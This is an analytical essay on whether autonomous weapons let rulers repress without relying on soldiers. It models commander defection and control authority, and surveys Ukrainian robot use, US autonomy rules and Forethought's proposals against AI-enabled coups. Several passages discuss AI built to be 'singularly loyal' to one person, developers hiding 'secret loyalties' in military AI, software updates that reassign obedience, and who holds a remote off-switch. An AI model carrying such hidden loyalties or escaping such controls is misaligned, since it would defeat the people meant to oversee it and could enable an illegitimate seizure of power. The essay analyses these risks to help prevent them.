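### The case that machines free a ruler from his soldiers

Versions of this argument go back at least thirty years. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, cites Charles Dunlap's 1995 remark that "high technology weapons make large numbers of soldiers irrelevant", and applies it to wars between states. In a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Heather Roff made a similar argument about repression. She wrote that rulers have always relied on people to terrorise the population, and have had to keep those people content with money, status or favours. A ruler with autonomous weapons could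 stop paying them, and might also use the weapons to intimidate the powerful supporters whose loyalty he used to buy.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument much further in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Today even a dictator needs many people to fight and administer for him, and their reluctance to follow unlawful or cruel orders limits what he can do. AI systems could instead be "singularly loyal", obeying only one person. The three researchers don't expect this to happen by default. But a head of state may press for it, a war may rush the decision, and designers may fail to specify whether the law or the leader comes first.

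In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that American soldiers would strongly resist helping a president break the law, but that current law might allow the government to program robots to follow the president's instructions. He also thought that a plotter might need only a small share of the machines. If 10 per cent obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotter could make it look as if the coup had already succeeded.

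This last point applies better to coups than to uprisings, because clearing a city takes far more cooperation than seizing power. Ten per cent of the machines would be enough for a ruler facing a crowd only if they could clear the city without the rest.

Even partial automation could help a ruler, because less advanced robots could reduce the number of loyal people he needs, as a commenter on Roff's post pointed out. In the earlier example, a ruler with 100 battalions knew that 36 would refuse to fire, so he had to use some of those 36 once the protests required 70 battalions. If riot-control robots let 35 battalions do the work of 70, he can choose all 35 from the other 64.

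Von Knebel describes a slower effect, in which rulers who don't need mass armies have less reason to share power. Rulers who did need them often gave people the vote in return for military service, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would make repression more dangerous for the ruler.

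### The objection that commanders remain

If commanders decide whether an army defects, a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still faces the main risk, which is that the commanders will defect. Senior officers led most of the coups that Koehler and Albrecht found during mass uprisings, and a general who commands machines can turn against a ruler for the same reasons as one who commands soldiers.

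Machines could also let a defecting commander take more force with him. If they are programmed to obey him, he doesn't need the decades in command or the control over pay that Mohsen had.

The size of this danger depends on who controls the machines. Suppose that machines provide a share *a* of a unit's strength and people provide the rest, and that the commander's following share among the people is *c*. When he defects, the ruler loses this much of the unit if the machines answer to a control centre loyal to the ruler:

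(1 − *a*) × *c*

If the machines answer to the commander, the ruler loses more:

(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a*

The table uses invented numbers, with machines providing 60 per cent of the unit's strength.

| What happens | Loss without machines | Loss if machines answer to the ruler's centre | Loss if machines answer to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander defects and 80% of his people follow | 80% | 32% | 92% |
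| The commander defects and 10% of his people follow | 10% | 4% | 64% |
| The commander stays loyal and half his people desert | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The last row supports the original argument. As long as the commander is loyal, machines protect the ruler against desertion whoever controls them.

If the commander defects, the machines he controls add *a* × (1 − *c*) to the loss, so they matter most when few people would follow him. An officer as isolated as Admiral Berezovsky was in Crimea could still have handed over 60 per cent of such a unit. One reason officers stay loyal is that they are unsure whether their soldiers would follow them, and these machines would remove much of that doubt.

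Machines could also keep a cascade of defections among commanders going when it would otherwise have stopped. In the earlier example of ten companies, the first defection did not persuade a second commander when only 40 per cent of soldiers followed their own commander. If 60 per cent of each company were machines under its commander's control, a defecting commander would bring 76 per cent of his company's strength, and all ten companies would defect.

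The 92 per cent in the table is an upper limit, because the machines may need technicians who stay with the ruler. The ruler might also be able to switch the machines off but not get them back. In that case he would still lose 92 per cent of the unit, but the commander would gain only 32 per cent.

### Why a commander might obey instead

A commander's decision can depend on whether he expects his soldiers to obey, which the objection leaves out. Some commanders hold back from using force because they expect their soldiers to refuse orders, and machines remove that reason.

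The payoffs used earlier for Silverman's game show how this could work. Generals who saw a 20 per cent chance of mass defection replaced the ruler, because keeping him was worth 4 to them and replacing him was worth 6. If machines do most of the shooting and the chance falls to 5 per cent, keeping him is worth 10 − 30 × 0.05, or 8.5, so the generals obey even though their feelings about him haven't changed.

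A general who commands machines also loses his safest excuse for disobeying, which is that his forces can't carry out the order. If General Waker had commanded enough riot-control robots in Bangladesh, he could not have credibly claimed that his forces were unable to impose the lockdown. He would have had to obey or admit that he was unwilling.

A general may also become easier to replace, and one who knows this would have less power to bargain with the ruler. It takes years to fill a division with soldiers who trust their commander, but a ruler who can reassign machines electronically could give them to a more obedient officer the same day.

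Replacing soldiers with machines would not affect a commander who turns against the ruler for his own reasons, as Mohsen did. Machines would therefore help a ruler most in armies whose generals want to keep him in power but doubt their troops. It is hard to know how common such armies are, because generals who act on the expectation that their troops will refuse orders leave little evidence of it.

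### Who can give the machines orders

Control authority is the technical and legal power to give a machine orders it will carry out, and to take that power away from others. Different people may hold the legal and technical power. For example, a dismissed general has no right to command his robots, but he still controls them if nobody has changed the access codes.

| Who holds control authority | Who could still refuse to repress | What the ruler has to fear |
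|---|---|---|
| Unit commanders | Each commander, and the operators he depends on | A commander defects with nearly all of his unit's strength |
| The ruler, through a central staff | The central staff, technicians and suppliers | Whoever runs the centre turns it against him |
| Several officials, within legal limits | Any official whose approval the order needs, a court, and systems designed to reject unlawful orders | Officials block an order he wants carried out |

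Armies that use robots in combat have practical reasons to leave control with lower-ranking officers. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), Ukrainian officers say robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. An officer with a shared live picture of the battlefield could also coordinate units directly, without waiting for approval from above. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites an analyst who found Russia's Svod command system less centralised than some that Western countries have tried to build.

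Rulers already reserve some weapons for themselves. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes American doctrine, which defines nuclear command and control as authority that the president exercises through established lines of command. A president can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons because it would almost never arise. Thousands of robots policing a city would need orders all day, so a ruler would have to delegate command or give the robots standing instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that a military system may have to act when communications are down, or faster than a commander can intervene.

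Central control therefore replaces many commanders with a small staff that the ruler must trust completely. In an army of ten equal units like the one in the table, a commander who defects with his own machines and 80 per cent of his people takes 9.2 per cent of the army. If a centre controls all the machines, he takes only 3.2 per cent, but anyone who takes over the centre gets 60 per cent of the army at once. The ruler could split the centre into rival bodies, as rulers have long done with their armies, but the head of each body would then resemble a commander.

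Dividing control gives more people a chance to refuse an order. Suppose an order needs three officials' approval, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful one. The chance that at least one refuses is about 66 per cent. If the ruler instead picks three loyalists who each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the figure falls to about 14 per cent. The number of approvals required therefore matters less than whether the ruler can choose and dismiss the officials.

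### The people who remain

An army with few soldiers still needs people to operate, repair, supply and update its machines. Any of these people might refuse to help with repression, but their position would differ from a soldier's.

The reader who commented on Roff's post thought remote operators would be easier to control than soldiers. A ruler would need fewer of them, digital records would show what each one did, and a few armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators at a handful of sites. A soldier can aim high and claim to have missed, but an operator's shot leaves a recording. Operators also work far from the crowd, so protesters cannot talk to them as the crowds in Petrograd talked to soldiers.

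Yet operators may have more power to stop an operation than the same number of soldiers. If each controls ten robots, a walkout by fifty operators disables 500. They also work in the same few rooms, so they could act at the same moment more easily than soldiers scattered across a city. The ruler's best protection would be to automate their work as well, or to train replacements in advance.

Technicians have similar power, but it takes effect more slowly. A robot with a flat battery or a broken track is useless until someone recharges or repairs it. A strike by technicians might not save a crowd on the first day, but it could matter in an uprising that lasts for weeks.

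Automation may also reduce the number of officers. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military CommandRuctures*, a scholar and US Army reserve officer argues that AI agents could take over routine planning and let much smaller staffs do the work of today's headquarters. He wants to keep humans involved and expects the change to make armies more effective. But the officers who objected to General Waker in person were majors and colonels, and a general with a smaller staff would hear from fewer of them.

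Suppliers can refuse too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company whose safeguards prevented the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The government pressed Anthropic to remove the safeguards. After the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude's removal from all military systems. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* dates the designation to 27 February 2026. A supplier could therefore withhold its own product but could not stop the government from turning to another company. Its refusal would hinder the army more if no substitute were ready when an uprising began.

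The people with the most power may be those who can change the software. An update could lock out a general, or make every machine obey someone new. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", in which a developer builds AI systems that appear to serve the army but will follow someone else's orders. That person could lead a defection without military rank or the agreement of any of the machines' official commanders. This would require much more capable AI than the researchers saw in 2025, when they judged that it would be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed.

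### How much armies have automated

Ukraine shows how quickly an army can replace people with robots in some jobs. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cites defence ministry figures showing that the country's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Bidochko describes one regiment in which robots carry out up to 90 per cent of deliveries.

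Ground robots do much less fighting than supply and evacuation work. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation, and 2 per cent involve combat. But in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines in the autumn without any soldiers. Russian drones defeated them, but Axe thinks a later attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

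Russia also uses many ground robots, although their number is uncertain. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) also reports a separate count by Ukraine's General Staff of only 3,213 since 2022. Ukraine says the losses have forced Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. If so, an army that loses its machines still needs soldiers willing to take over their work. Protesters could rarely destroy robots on this scale, but units that had defected might.

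Carrying ammunition is different from controlling a crowd. A robot that brings water to a trench replaces a soldier who was risking his life, but it doesn't directly help a general whose infantry won't shoot. It could help a ruler indirectly by letting him keep an army in the field with fewer conscripts. Police have used a robot to kill at least once, in Dallas in 2016, but officers chose the target and steered the robot to him.

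### Rules about who commands the machines

Most existing rules require human involvement but don't specify how many people or whom they must answer to. Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons, have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, they also agreed that weapon systems must operate within a responsible human chain of command.

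In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive in January 2023, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The quoted phrase has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not even agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

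In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the standard more specific. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) had argued that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, partly because the military was adopting these weapons faster than Congress was acting.

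These requirements could prevent accidents and unlawful attacks, but a president with one loyal operator might be able to meet most of them. They leave open whether that operator could be dismissed for refusing an order. Targeting records could help a court convict someone who ordered a massacre, but they could also help a ruler find an operator who missed on purpose.

The United States is also changing who manages its drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers (2026) reported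 in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that there were doubts about whether Congress would pass the bill meant to fund it.

The name "Autonomous Warfare Command" does not show how much authority its commander would have over drones. The mission in the memo emphasises building and sustaining unmanned systems with industry, and an officer who buys drones cannot necessarily order them to attack. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create its own component of the command. The danger would be greater if the command also held the access codes or controlled software updates for drones across the services.

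### Proposals to keep control divided

Forethought recommends that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to keep the existing chain of command and give junior commanders small groups of autonomous weapons. A general could then use a large force only through human subordinates, any of whom might refuse. This would preserve the kind of resistance that Waker met from his officers. But each subordinate could defect with nearly all of his group, so the groups would have to be small, because coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions.

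Another proposal would let large groups of weapons act together but require several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might also have a veto. Armies would resist this if it slowed them down in a war. A Pentagon memo of January 2026, quoted by CIGI, called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. One answer is to require many approvals for operations at home and few for fighting abroad, though a ruler could then try to pass off an uprising as a foreign attack.

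The weapons could also be built to reject unlawful orders. An article from the Modern War Institute argues on military grounds for technical limits on what an autonomous system may do and against which targets. It argues that commanders will not use a system with confidence unless they can limit it, although some people think such limits slow innovation. The argument is persuasive for preventing mistakes in battle but weaker for preventing a coup, because the person setting the limits may be the one planning the coup.

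Legal limits also need someone to interpret them. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about which orders are lawful, and a leader could use AI to prepare plausible justifications. Forethought points out that if the machines deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. If they relied on their own reading of the law, someone might find a loophole. The three researchers recommend testing the systems on an enormous range of unusual cases, but admit that testers will not find every one.

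The Forethought proposal that bears most directly on soldiers is a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Only the human army would be allowed to deal with an insurrection, so soldiers would keep their power to refuse. Forethought's researchers call this idea more speculative than their others. It would work only if the army still had enough soldiers for the task, the ruler could not lift the ban in an emergency, and the weapons could distinguish citizens from the foreign invaders they were allowed to fight. The rulers with the most to fear from their own soldiers also have the least reason to accept such a ban. Forethought's proposals are mainly meant for democracies.

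The researchers also want armies to buy from several independent suppliers, so that one developer's secret loyalties could not affect every machine. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for an army to do without one that objects, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

Finally, they suggest a remote off-switch that humans control and that works even if the AI does not behave as intended. It could stop a coup, but its value depends on who holds it. A ruler with the only switch could disarm generals trying to restrain him, and a plotter who stole it could disable the units defending the government. Giving separate switches to several institutions would make it harder for one person to seize power, but would also give a foreign enemy more ways to shut down the army.

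A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as terms in a supplier's contract, are hard for one person to remove, and that many people would try to seize power only if it were easy. The risk of removal is a good reason to adopt the safeguards before the machines enter service, while the leader still needs soldiers and officers who might object to removing the safeguards.
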